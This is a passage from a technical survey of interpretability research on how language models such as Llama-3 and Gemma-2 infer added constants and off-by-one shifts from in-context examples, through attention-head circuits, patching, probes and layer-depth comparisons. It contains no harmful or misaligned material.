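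### How the heads read each example

Each token adds a term to a head's output at the last position. Hu and colleagues projected these terms onto the head's six directions to measure how much each token contributes to the code for k. The attention weights were highest, and the information about k strongest, at the output tokens, such as 20 and 58 in the examples 3→20 and 41→58.

To find out what information these tokens provide, the researchers used a prompt whose examples had different constants and compared each output token's contribution with the code for every k from 1 to 30. Each contribution best matched the code for its own example's difference, y − x. The published result is for one randomly chosen prompt, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how reliable it is. In Qwen, the best match was sometimes off by 10 or 20.

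The heads probably do not calculate the difference themselves. Since a head's output-value matrix is fixed, it can only add something that depends on x to something that depends on y if the two numbers have separate codes in the residual stream. A periodic code for the difference requires multiplication:

cos(θy − θx) = cos θy cos θx + sin θy sin θx

where θ is the angle per unit, such as 36° for period 10. An earlier part of the network must therefore have combined x and y at the output token already. Hu and colleagues do not trace this step, although it is where the model works out k from each example.

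Once the difference is available, combining the examples is easy. Because the slope is fixed at 1, each example alone determines k, so a weighted sum of the examples' codes strengthens the signal for the correct k. Wang and colleagues found the same additive pattern in word tasks.

Averaging the codes can give a different result from averaging the numbers. Suppose half of the examples add 12 and the other half add 22. Least squares with a slope of 1 gives a constant of 17. But the units part of the code is the same for 12 and 22, so its average still indicates a last digit of 2, not 7. A model that relied on these heads should therefore add 12, 22 or some other number ending in 2. Such prompts could distinguish this mechanism from regression, but Hu and colleagues do not report the model's outputs on them.

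### Whether later examples correct earlier errors

Hu and colleagues also propose that the examples do more than add up. If the head reads a faulty signal from one example, they suggest, later examples tend to correct it. Their evidence comes from 100 ordinary prompts for each k. At each of the five output tokens, they measured how strongly the residual stream matched the head's vector for the correct k. They then calculated the correlations between the ten pairs of positions, and added up the negative and the positive ones separately. The table gives the averages over the 30 constants:

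| Model and head | Sum of negative correlations | Sum of positive correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 15, head 2 | −2.01 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 15, head 1 | −1.95 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 13, head 6 | −0.76 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 21, head 0 | −1.84 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 21, head 5 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 21, head 2 | −0.37 | 2.62 |

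For the strongest Llama head, the ten correlations add up to −2.01 + 0.27 = −1.74. This may look small for ten pairs, but five signals cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. If each signal has a variance of 1, the variance of their total is

5 + 2 × (sum of the ten correlations)

The sum of the correlations cannot go below −2.5, because the variance of the total cannot be negative. A sum of −1.74 gives the total a variance of about 1.5 across prompts, compared with 5 if the signals were independent. This measurement leaves out the head's attention weights on the examples, so the reduction in the variance of its output could be smaller.

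The correlations are strong, but they do not show that the model corrects errors. All the examples in these prompts were correct, and the measurement recorded only the strength of the signal for the correct k, not whether an example signaled a wrong value, such as 21 when k is 17. At most, the results show that when the signal from one example is weak, the signals from others tend to be stronger.

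The same correlations could arise without any example responding to another. If some process divided a roughly fixed amount of signal among the five examples, a larger share for one would leave less for the rest. Every pair would have a correlation of −0.25, and the sum would be −2.5. The head's attention weights divide a fixed total in this way, but the measurement excludes them, so the cause would have to be something else. A single property of the prompt that strengthened some signals and weakened others is a less likely explanation, because the signals it strengthened would be positively correlated with each other.

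An intervention could show whether the signals from later examples depend on earlier ones. In experiments on words, Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the examples but let the last position attend to all of them. If doing the same here removed the negative correlations, the later signals would have to depend on the earlier examples. The next step would be to add an error to the prompt, such as 3→24 when the other examples add 17. If later examples correct this error, their signals should shift away from the code for 21, the constant that 3→24 implies, and preventing the shift should make the answers worse.

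The results for Qwen are another reason for caution, because the negative correlations are clear in only one of its three heads. They are much weaker in head 5 of layer 21, which conveys k best of the three. In head 2, the signals mostly rise and fall together. A head can therefore carry information about k without this pattern, although these heads explain only a small part of Qwen's performance. In Llama-3.2-3B, the pattern is clear in two of the three heads.

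### The connection with ordinary addition

Language models use a similar code for the numbers in a written sum such as 25 + 17. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that a combination of a straight line and waves describes the residual stream at the position of a number a well:

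a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line together with a circle forms a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call this a helical representation.

To test whether the models use the helix, researchers changed one number in each prompt, then replaced the activations at that number with the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's actual activations and 3.09 for a polynomial approximation with the same number of terms.

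Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On a circle with period 10, 25 lies at 180° and 17 at 252°. The angles add up to 432°, or 72° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine them, and later layers turn the result into scores for the possible answers.

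This suggests how the model might handle prompts with examples. In a written sum, attention brings the second number to the last position. When the model has to infer k, the three heads could deliver it in the same form, and the layers that normally add two numbers would then add it to the query. This would also explain how one vector can work for every query, because the later MLPs could multiply the query's coordinates by those of k, as adding angles requires.

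So far, the main evidence for this account is that both codes use periods of 2, 5 and 10. Their slower waves differ, but over constants from 1 to 30, a wave of period 50 may be hard to distinguish from a line combined with a wave of period 100. Even if the periods match, the codes could lie along different directions in the residual stream, and then the circuit for ordinary addition could not read k directly.

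A test of this kind exists for other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes probes that learned the periodic code from addition problems in a Llama model. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the model's answers to questions about hours, months and weekdays. If changing activations along the directions from ordinary addition also changed the inferred k, that would be much better evidence for a shared circuit than similar periods are.

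The task fixes the slope at 1, so the experiments with k cover only the intercept of an affine function. The rule "multiply by 3, then add 2" gives the examples 1→5, 2→8 and 3→11, where the differences y − x are 4, 6 and 8. No single constant fits all three examples, so heads that add up the codes for these differences would not recover the rule. The model would first have to find the slope by comparing examples with each other.

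Multiplying by a slope may also require more than the helical code. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested multiplication by 1.5 in GPT-J, the helix raised the score of the original answer by up to 5.16, less than the 6.65 from the same number of principal components. On addition problems, the helix did better than the principal components, with 7.21 against 6.13.

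## How a model learns an unexpected +1 from examples

Hu and colleagues found that the output token of each example already carries the difference between output and input, but they did not work out how it gets there. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren traced a similar rule back through more of the network. In their prompts, every completed sum is one too large, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". A model that picks up the rule should answer 7, and one that ignores the examples should answer 6.

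The experiment used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and numbers up to 999. The correct answer never appeared among the answers in the examples, so the models could not get it by copying. All six learned to add the 1 to some extent and improved when given more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 14B were almost perfect with eight.

### Induction heads

The explanation builds on a known mechanism for copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of attention heads that complete a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Brown" and later the word "Ada" again:

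1. At "Brown", a previous-token head attends to the word before and adds to the residual stream the information that "Ada" preceded this word.
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer looks for positions that carry this information. It attends to "Brown" and makes it more likely as the next word.

The second head is the induction head. One layer is not enough because "Brown" and the second "Ada" share no information at the start (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

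Olsson and colleagues also proposed a looser version, in which the head attends to something similar to the current word and promotes something similar to what followed it. They suggested that such heads produce most in-context learning in large models. They described their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the mechanism gets more complex in larger models but works on the same principle.

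Copying fails on the off-by-one prompt because it would return 3 or 5. The model has to apply the change shown in the examples to a new sum. Ye and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary induction, which infers a constant, from what they call function induction, which infers the function f(x) = x + 1, where x is the ordinary sum.

### Path patching

With activation patching, a change to one head spreads through all the later layers. If the answer changes, the head may have acted on it directly or through any of the heads after it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these routes. To test whether a head sends information about the +1 directly to some target, Ye and colleagues proceeded as follows:

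1. Run the model on a prompt with ordinary sums and on the same prompt with off-by-one sums, and save all activations.
2. Repeat the off-by-one run with this head's output taken from the ordinary run, while holding the other heads at their off-by-one outputs. The change can now reach the target only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Save the target's new value.
3. Run the off-by-one prompt again, set only the target to the saved value, and recompute everything after it.

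The target can be the output scores or an input to a later head. For each run, let D be the score of the ordinary answer (6) minus the score of the off-by-one answer (7). D is high on ordinary prompts and lower on off-by-one prompts. The head's effect is the share of the gap between these two values of D that the replacement closes. An effect of 100% would mean the model had gone back to ordinary addition.

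### The circuit in Gemma-2

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. Ye and colleagues looked for one in Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers of 16 heads, using sums of single digits. They started from the output scores, kept heads with an effect above 2%, and then searched for the heads that feed those. This gave 18 of the model's 672 heads, in three groups:

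| Group | Number | Layers | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | The "=" just before each example's answer |
| Function induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | The examples' answers, from the last "=" |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | The current token and the start-of-text marker |

In the proposed account, the early layers compute the ordinary answer at each "=". After "1+1=", this answer is 2, but the next token is 3. At the 3, the previous-token heads retrieve the ordinary answer from the "=" and encode the mismatch. At the last "=", where the ordinary answer is 6, the function induction heads collect this information from the examples and shift the answer towards 7. The consolidation heads then balance 6 against 7.

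Path patching supports the connections between the groups, but the content of the signals is less certain. To test whether the previous-token heads carry a +1, Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to the first answer in prompts such as "2=2, 3=". This raised the score of 4, as a +1 signal would, but it also raised the score of 2. They suggest that averaging the outputs and changing the kind of prompt may have lost information.

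The model may also need an MLP to compare the draft with the given answer, for the same reason that the heads Hu and colleagues studied probably could not compute a difference themselves. Activation patching showed that MLPs matter at some positions, but Ye and colleagues analyzed only attention heads.

The circuit is also incomplete. One of the function induction heads is in layer 25, before the earliest previous-token head in layer 29, so it must get its information from components outside the circuit.

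### Removing the function induction heads

With 16 examples, Gemma-2 gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums. After this change, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

Besides removing the +1, this replacement could have pushed the model towards the ordinary answer, because these heads together promote that answer on ordinary sums. But setting the six heads' outputs to zero produced the same 0% and 100%, as did mean ablation with averages from ordinary sums. The heads are therefore necessary for the +1 but not for the addition.

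Removing the previous-token heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely, whether the sums were one or two too large.

The search for the circuit used prompts with only four examples, to save computation. Gemma-2 gave the correct off-by-one answer on only 33% of these prompts. Path patching can still detect small changes in the scores, but it could miss heads that contribute only when more examples have made the rule clear. The results with 16 examples show that the heads found in the search still matter, but one would have to repeat the search with 16 examples to find out whether other heads also contribute.

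### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. It is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is knocked out. It is complete if it contains all the components the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary ones. Minimality conflicts with the other two criteria. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that if only faithfulness and completeness counted, the entire network would trivially be the best circuit.

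For faithfulness, Ye and colleagues compared the average of D in three cases:

| Model and prompt | D |
|---|---|
| Whole model, ordinary sums | 7.17 |
| Whole model, off-by-one sums | −1.26 |
| Circuit only, off-by-one sums | 0.56 |

The circuit recovers 7.17 − 0.56 = 6.61 of the total difference of 8.43, or 78.4%. D is still positive, so with the circuit alone, 6 scores higher than 7 on average. The circuit would have to recover more than 85% of the difference for 7, the off-by-one answer, to score higher.

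A further search found seven more heads that each changed the result by more than 1.5 percentage points. Adding the six that helped raised the figure to 89%, enough to make 7 the preferred answer on average. Adding the seventh, which works against the +1, lowered it to 82%, too low to make 7 the preferred answer. The lower figure arguably describes the model better, since leaving out a head because it lowers the score makes the circuit look more faithful without making it more complete.

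To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, compared D, and repeated this for many sets of heads. The two values rose and fell together, but the whole model usually stayed slightly closer to the off-by-one answer, so heads outside the circuit must also contribute to it. Ye and colleagues call the circuit partially complete.

The circuit did better on minimality. For every head in it, the researchers found a set of other heads such that, once that set was removed, removing the head as well changed the result by more than 2%. This test is fairly easy to pass because they chose the sets by hand.

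### A +1 made of partial signals

If the function induction heads carry the +1, adding their outputs while the model processes a prompt without that rule should make it add 1. Ye and colleagues used prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model should repeat the 3. For each input x from 0 to 9, they added one head's output at the last "=" and recorded how the score of every digit changed. They included three weaker heads with effects between 1% and 2%.

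Added together, the outputs of the nine heads favour x + 1, although no head produced a clean +1 on its own. Head 7 in layer 39, which had an effect of 27% in the path patching, promotes x + 1. Head 1 in layer 32 promotes all digits greater than x. One of the weaker heads suppresses x, and another suppresses x − 1. Ye and colleagues also describe a head that promotes both x − 1 and x + 1.

The following example shows how such signals can combine for x = 3. The numbers are invented and give every signal the same strength:

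| Signal | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote x − 1 and x + 1, suppress x | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promote digits greater than x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppress x − 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the sum of the heads' outputs singles out 4. Each head that Hu and colleagues found for k could convey most of the information when scaled up, but scaling up a head that promotes every digit larger than x would never single out x + 1.

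In the same test, the consolidation heads surprisingly opposed the function induction heads, together favouring x over x + 1. Three of them suppress digits other than x, and one promotes those digits. Ye and colleagues chose the name because these heads sit in the last two layers, process information locally and seem to weigh the two answers, but they say the exact role is unclear. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already found heads in GPT-2 that reliably work against the correct answer, and speculated that such heads reduce the penalty for confident mistakes.

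### Other models and other shifts

Path patching also found three function induction heads in Llama-3 8B, seven in Mistral 7B and six in Llama-2 7B. Removing them brought back ordinary addition in all three models. In Mistral, the consolidation heads were weaker and less consistent. In Llama-2, the combined signal was closer to +2 than to +1, which may explain why this model was right only 6% of the time on small numbers.

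In Llama-2, none of these heads is among the ten that Todd and colleagues found to have the largest average indirect effects. Those ten are in layers 9 to 16, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model adds the 1 late because this is the second step of the task and needs the sum first. But the two sets of heads also come from different tasks, and Todd and colleagues' ranking can miss heads that matter only for arithmetic.

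Ye and colleagues then tested whether Gemma-2 uses the same six heads for other tasks with a shift as the second step:

- In off-by-k addition, the sums are wrong by −2, −1 or 2. Some heads adjust their signals to k. Head 13 in layer 25, for instance, mainly promotes shifts of two in either direction.
- In shifted multiple choice, the examples give the letter after the correct one, so A becomes B.
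- In a Caesar cipher, each letter stands for another a fixed number of places along the alphabet, such as c for a.
- In base-8 addition, 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41.

Removing the six heads greatly reduced accuracy on the shifted version of all four tasks, and the model often gave the ordinary answer instead. On the tasks with letters, accuracy was still 12% for multiple choice and 36% for the cipher. When the three weaker heads were also removed, both fell to about zero, so those three may matter more for letters than for numbers.

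The results for base 8 need a closer look. When the units digits add up to 8 or more, the base-8 answer looks like the ordinary answer plus 2. Otherwise the two are the same. Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 examples and tested 100 prompts of each kind:

| Sum of the units digits | Example | Correct change | Changed the right digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 60 + 16 = 76 | None | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50, not 48 | +2 | 16% |
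| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43, not 41 | +2 | 14% |

The model mostly gave the ordinary answer, which is correct in the first row. Without the function induction heads, it never changed a digit. The heads can therefore supply an occasional +2, but the model has not learned when to apply it, which overall accuracy would not have shown.

### Inferring a function or correcting a known one

Ye and colleagues say that the model infers the function x + 1, which is right in the sense that the examples determine the shift and the model applies it to sums it has not seen. But the model can already add. In the proposed circuit, it uses the examples only to measure how far its own draft answer is from the given one, so it learns a single-number correction to addition.

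That makes the task much easier than finding a slope and an intercept. Let gᵢ be the ordinary sum in example i and yᵢ the given answer, and suppose the model has to find the b in y = g + b. One gradient descent step from b = 0 with η = 1 gives

b = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − gᵢ)

which is the average mismatch, and also the exact least-squares answer. A circuit that averages mismatches is therefore consistent with gradient descent, but with one unknown constant the same is true of almost any sensible method.

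The model might recognise one of a few familiar shifts, such as "the next one", rather than estimate a number. The shared heads for digits and letters fit this idea, because moving one place along a sequence makes sense for both. So do the findings that Gemma-2 and Llama-3 generally did worse on larger shifts, and that Gemma-2 could handle the cipher only for shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. However, Hu and colleagues found that Llama-3 can add constants up to 30, and a list of familiar shifts would have to be long to include all of those.

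Testing a rule that doubles the sum would be more informative, because adding the same number to every sum cannot reproduce it. After "1+1=4, 1+2=6, 2+2=8", doubling gives 12 for 3 + 3, whereas adding the average mismatch of 3 gives 9. Ye and colleagues studied only shifts and do not claim that the mechanism extends to every function.

Pretrained models are still worse at inferring an altered rule from examples than at following one stated in the prompt. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with changed rules, leaving out questions where ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer. Qwen2.5 72B reached 44.1% with 512 examples, compared with 81.7% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. GPT-5, which can reason in writing before it answers, improved steadily up to about 32 examples.

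Small models trained from scratch did not reproduce the behaviour. Ye and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on prompts with five examples each. Half the prompts used ordinary sums and half used sums that were one too large. The models were right about half the time on each kind, so they had not learned to tell from the examples which rule applied. When the wrong sums were two too large instead, 76% of the models' answers were one too large. No training prompt had used that rule, so the models seem to have averaged the two tasks.

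### Redundant heads

Removing six heads eliminated the +1 in Gemma-2, but Llama-3 still found k on 43% of prompts after Hu and colleagues ablated their three heads. The tasks may partly explain the difference. In off-by-one addition, the model has a strong tendency to give the ordinary answer, so it can switch to that answer even if other heads still carry some of the +1. With an arbitrary k, the model has no such default, so a weak remaining signal may be enough to find k.

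An informal experiment posted on a forum suggests that Llama-3 8B has several ways to infer a full affine rule. The prompt listed pairs such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), which follow y = 2x + 3. When the residual stream was patched into a prompt without examples, the earliest layer that transferred some form of the rule was layer 12. Removing all the heads in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the model's answer to the full prompt, but the earliest layer that transferred the rule became layer 14, and heads in layer 13 became much more active. Removing layer 13 moved the earliest transfer to layer 16, and heads in layer 15 became more active. The heads that Hu and colleagues found for k are also in layers 13 and 15. However, the post covers a single rule and gives no accuracy figures, so its evidence is only preliminary.

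Researchers have closely studied heads that take over in this way in GPT-2. When GPT-2 is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three heads copy "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. They find backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head before and after the main heads are removed, and looking for heads where the effect grows. The same comparison could identify the heads behind the 43% accuracy in Llama-3.

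Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups don't switch on. Suppose a main component adds 10 to the correct answer's score, and a later one always subtracts 40% of that. Removing the main component takes away 10 but also ends the subtraction of 4, so the score falls by only 6, as if a backup had made up the other 4.

To distinguish the two explanations, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the strength of the main signal. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal gets weak, while a constant counterweight should respond in proportion to any change. On true-or-false questions in four language models, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded reliably in proportion, and 52 of these were counterweights.

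The consolidation heads in Gemma-2 could be counterweights of this kind, since they promote the ordinary answer when the function induction heads promote the number after it. If so, their opposition should shrink steadily as the +1 signal weakens, and the function induction heads contribute more than ablation suggests.

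## Where in the network the answer forms

In Llama-3, the heads that carry an added constant are near the middle of the network, in layers 13 and 15. In Gemma-2, the heads behind the unexpected +1 are mostly in the last third. These findings don't have to conflict, because a network can work out a rule, use it and settle on an answer at different depths. For the prompt "1→5, 2→8, 3→11, 4→", three events matter:

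- The rule becomes readable when a probe can extract "multiply by 3, then add 2" from the activations.
- The network applies the rule when it combines it with the query, 4.
- The answer becomes the preferred output when 14 scores higher than any other token.

### A method for each event

Probes detect when the rule becomes readable. Researchers train one on each layer's activations and look for the depth at which its accuracy rises.

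Patching can show where the network applies the rule. Suppose the source prompt follows the rule 3x + 2 and ends with the query 4, while the target prompt follows another rule and ends with the query 5. A researcher copies the residual stream at the last position from the source run into the target run after a chosen layer. If the model outputs 17, the copied activations carried the rule, and later layers applied it to the 5. If it outputs 14, the activations already held the finished answer. Repeating this at every layer shows where the output changes from 17 to 14.

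The logit lens shows at which layer the answer becomes the preferred output. It applies the network's final readout to the residual stream of a middle layer, as if the network ended there. Suppose the readout takes the score of "14" from the stream's first entry and the score of "15" from its second. After a middle layer, the stream is (1, 2, 8), where the third entry is a code for 14 that later layers have yet to convert into a score. The lens gives 15, although a probe could find 14 in the third entry. If a later layer adds (6, 0, 0), the stream becomes (7, 2, 8) and the lens gives 14.

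*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups the logit lens with probes as tools that find correlations between activations and outputs. Activation patching changes the activations, so it can test whether they cause the outputs.

Transformers trained on regression output a number instead of token scores. Fu and colleagues trained a linear readout for each layer of such a network. These readouts are probes for the answer, and may detect it at an earlier layer than the network's own readout would.

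### Moment vector first, weight vector later

Akyürek and colleagues looked inside their regression-trained transformers for the moment vector Xᵀy (the sum of the inputs weighted by their outputs) and the least-squares weight vector w. The problems had four input dimensions, and the main models had 16 layers.

Each combination of layer and number of examples has its own trained probe. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations over all positions, using learned weights that are the same for every prompt. It then passes the average through either a linear map or an MLP with 512 hidden units.

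The moment vector became readable at around layer 7 of 16, and the weight vector at around layer 12. Neither was readable from the input layer. The MLP probe read both vectors more accurately than the linear probe did, so the network stores them in a nonlinear form, unlike the hand-built constructions.

The probes used activations at the positions of the example outputs. Under a causal mask, these activations cannot depend on the query that follows. This suggests that the network summarises the examples in advance. By contrast, the linear attention layer that takes a gradient step computes its prediction without storing the weight vector w.

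However, the MLP probe could be doing part of the computation itself. In four dimensions, w depends only on the four entries of Xᵀy and the ten distinct entries of XᵀX. If the activations contain these 14 numbers, an MLP with 512 hidden units may be able to approximate w from them.

The researchers also trained a control model on prompts where every entry of w was 1. This model can add up the entries of the query and ignore the examples. On prompts with random weights, the probes did significantly worse on the control model than on the main model, so their success on the main model is not just a result of passing the inputs through a transformer. But the control model did not need to keep any information about the example outputs, whereas any network that learns from examples would have to, whether or not it computes Xᵀy as a step.

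Gradient descent and ridge regression would both compute Xᵀy before the weight vector w, so the order in which the two quantities appear does not identify the algorithm either. The first step of gradient descent from zero gives a multiple of Xᵀy, and ridge regression multiplies Xᵀy by an inverse matrix to get w.

### Changing the slope inside a network

A network can solve y = wx without computing w. Given the example (2, 6) and the query 4, it can compute the slope, w = 6/2 = 3, and multiply it by 4 to get 12. Or it can divide the query by the example's input, 4/2 = 2, and multiply the example's output, 6, by the result, which also gives 12.

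Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tested which networks use w. They trained 25 small transformers on y = wx, with one to five layers and between 2 and 32 numbers in the residual stream. They proposed four criteria for deciding that a network uses w:

- A probe can read w from the activations.
- Networks that represent w better also predict better.
- w explains nearly all of the variance in some layer's activations.
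- Changing w in the activations changes the output to match.

They call the third criterion weak causal evidence, but it involves no intervention and so shows only a correlation, which leaves the last criterion as the only test of causation.

The slope w was usually readable in larger networks but often not in smaller ones. Some networks represented w². For the causal test, the researchers fitted a map from w and w² to the activations, used it to set the slope represented in the activations to 0.5 for every prompt, and divided the output by the query to see which slope the network applied. This worked in 4 of the 25 networks, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. In networks that represented w², the outputs matched slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since both have the same square. Some of the failures probably come from networks where w was not readable.

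Even if an intervention of this kind succeeds for one function, it may not work for others. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers, including a 16-layer model for linear regression with six input dimensions, on fixed lists of tasks. They found that the models mainly represent a task on the list as a mixture of learned vectors, one for each training task, and adjust the mixture as the prompt gets longer.

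For tasks outside the list, the models use directions nearly perpendicular to these vectors, but these directions emerge only when the list is varied enough. Changing the activations along the directions for known tasks may therefore have little effect on how a model handles a new function.

### A difference that Llama computes early and uses later

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used probes and patching on the same quantity in a pretrained 32-layer model. Each prompt was a list of 29 numbers whose differences began to repeat partway through. One list includes 411, 417, 409 early on, with differences of 6 and −8. It ends with 444, 450, which also differ by 6, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442. The model cannot copy this answer, because no number occurs twice.

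Over 10,000 sequences, the model's predictions were off by 4.27 on average. This is not much better than repeating the last number, which would be off by about 5 because the differences lay between −9 and 9. The patching experiments used 100 sequences that the model continued correctly, so they explain its correct predictions but don't measure how often it makes them.

A linear probe could read the difference −8 at the position of 409 from about layer 7 onwards. As a control, the researchers tried to read it at the position of the last number, 450, and failed at every layer. Layer 7 is an approximate starting point, partly because each probe had 4,096 coefficients and only 4,500 training sequences. With so few sequences per coefficient, a linear fit greatly amplifies noise and could miss a weaker signal in earlier layers.

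For the patching experiment, they ran the model on a list in which every number was 100. They inserted the activations from the position of 409, from a chosen layer through the last one. Starting one layer later, they also inserted the last position's query vectors from the original run, so that the attention heads would attend to the right position. If the model retrieves the difference and adds it to the last number, it should output 92.

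The probability of the answer 92 rose clearly when patching started at layer 14 or later. The heads at the last position can therefore read the difference in layers 15 and above, at least seven layers after it becomes readable. Neither prompt's original continuation contained 92, so the model must have combined the stored −8 with a new number. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the difference. But because the researchers supplied the query vectors, the experiment does not show how the model finds the right position.

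Patching from earlier layers worked less well, which Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to information from the two prompts mixing. The starting point of layer 14 may therefore depend partly on how much can be replaced without disrupting the network, not only on when the network retrieves the difference.

### When control passes from the input to the output

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which a model stops depending on its input tokens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as what month comes two months after January. At each layer, they tried two interventions:

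- To change the input, they took the average activations at "February", subtracted those at "January", and added the result at the position of "January". The answer should move from March to April.
- To change the output, they compared the average activations at the last position in prompts that the model answers with "April" and with "March", and added the difference at the last position.

Changing the input worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the output worked in the last third. The same pattern appeared for changes to the number of months, and in questions about weekdays and clock times.

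Any model that moves information from the input tokens to the last position should show some version of this pattern. Once attention has copied the month, changing the activations at its original position has no effect. Before the last position contains the answer, the averages there for "April" and "March" hardly differ, so adding their difference does little. The sharpness of the change and its similar depth in all three tasks are more informative.

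In the late layers, changing only the direction of the activations changed the answer, while changing only their length had almost no effect. This fits the final readout, where lengthening a vector multiplies all the scores by the same factor and keeps their order the same.

The questions state the interval in words, so the model does not have to infer a rule from examples. The experiment therefore shows where the model applies a known rule and produces the answer, but not where it would infer a rule from examples.

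### Comparing depths

The table gives the findings as shares of each network's depth. The layers for k and for +1 come from work by Hu and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues.

| Event | Model and task | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment vector readable | Regression-trained, four dimensions | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Weight vector readable | Regression-trained, four dimensions | 12 of 16 | 75% |
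| Difference readable | Llama 3.1 8B, number sequences | 7 of 32 | 22% |
| Last position reads the difference | Llama 3.1 8B, number sequences | 15 of 32 and above | From 47% |
| Heads deliver the constant k | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13 and 15 of 32 | 41–47% |
| Heads supply the +1 | Gemma-2 9B | 25–39 of 42 | 60–93% |
| Control passes to the output | Three language models, calendar and clock questions | Varies | About 67% |

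The results for the Llama models are fairly consistent. The model computes a difference at the examples in the early layers, the last position collects that difference near the middle, and the answer becomes dominant about two-thirds of the way through. Yan and colleagues also found that task information was concentrated at middle depths in 12 pretrained models. The late heads for +1 are the exception, possibly because Gemma-2 has to compute the ordinary sum before correcting it.

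A comparison between the two kinds of model is much less meaningful. The four-dimensional weight vector depends on all the examples, while a difference depends on only two neighbouring numbers, so, as expected, the difference appears earlier. The studies also used different probes, one an MLP and the other a linear map. The fraction of depth may even be the wrong measure. The moment vector and the difference both became readable at about layer 7, and if a calculation needs a certain number of successive steps, the number of layers matters more than the fraction.

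### Quantities that are readable but not used

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) tested directly whether a network uses the quantities that probes find in it. They trained 10-layer transformers to convert numbers to other bases one digit at a time. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is the remainder after dividing ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ by B, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

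For N = 100, B = 8 and D = 1, the formula first gives 8¹ = 8, then 100/8 = 12.5, which rounds down to 12. Dividing 12 by 8 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the correct digit because 100 is written as 144 in base 8. Three networks trained from different starting weights averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases absent from training.

Linear probes seemed to confirm that the networks follow the formula. At the position of D, the probes recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly at layer 0 and explained 96% of the variance in both N/Bᴰ and its rounded value at layer 2. A linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% of the variance in Bᴰ and 50% in N/Bᴰ and its rounded value. The final digit became readable late in the network, at the output positions.

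If the output positions get the quotient from the position of D, then replacing what they read there should change the answer. Suppose the replacement comes from a prompt with N = 200 and the same base and digit position. The quotient there is 25, and the remainder is 1, so the answer should change from 4 to 1. Darade and Thorat made replacements of this kind by patching the keys and values that the output positions read from the position of D, in every layer:

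| What differs in the other prompt | Keeps the original answer | Gives the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only N | 100% | 0% |
| Only B | 100% | 0% |
| Only D | 0% | 99.84% |

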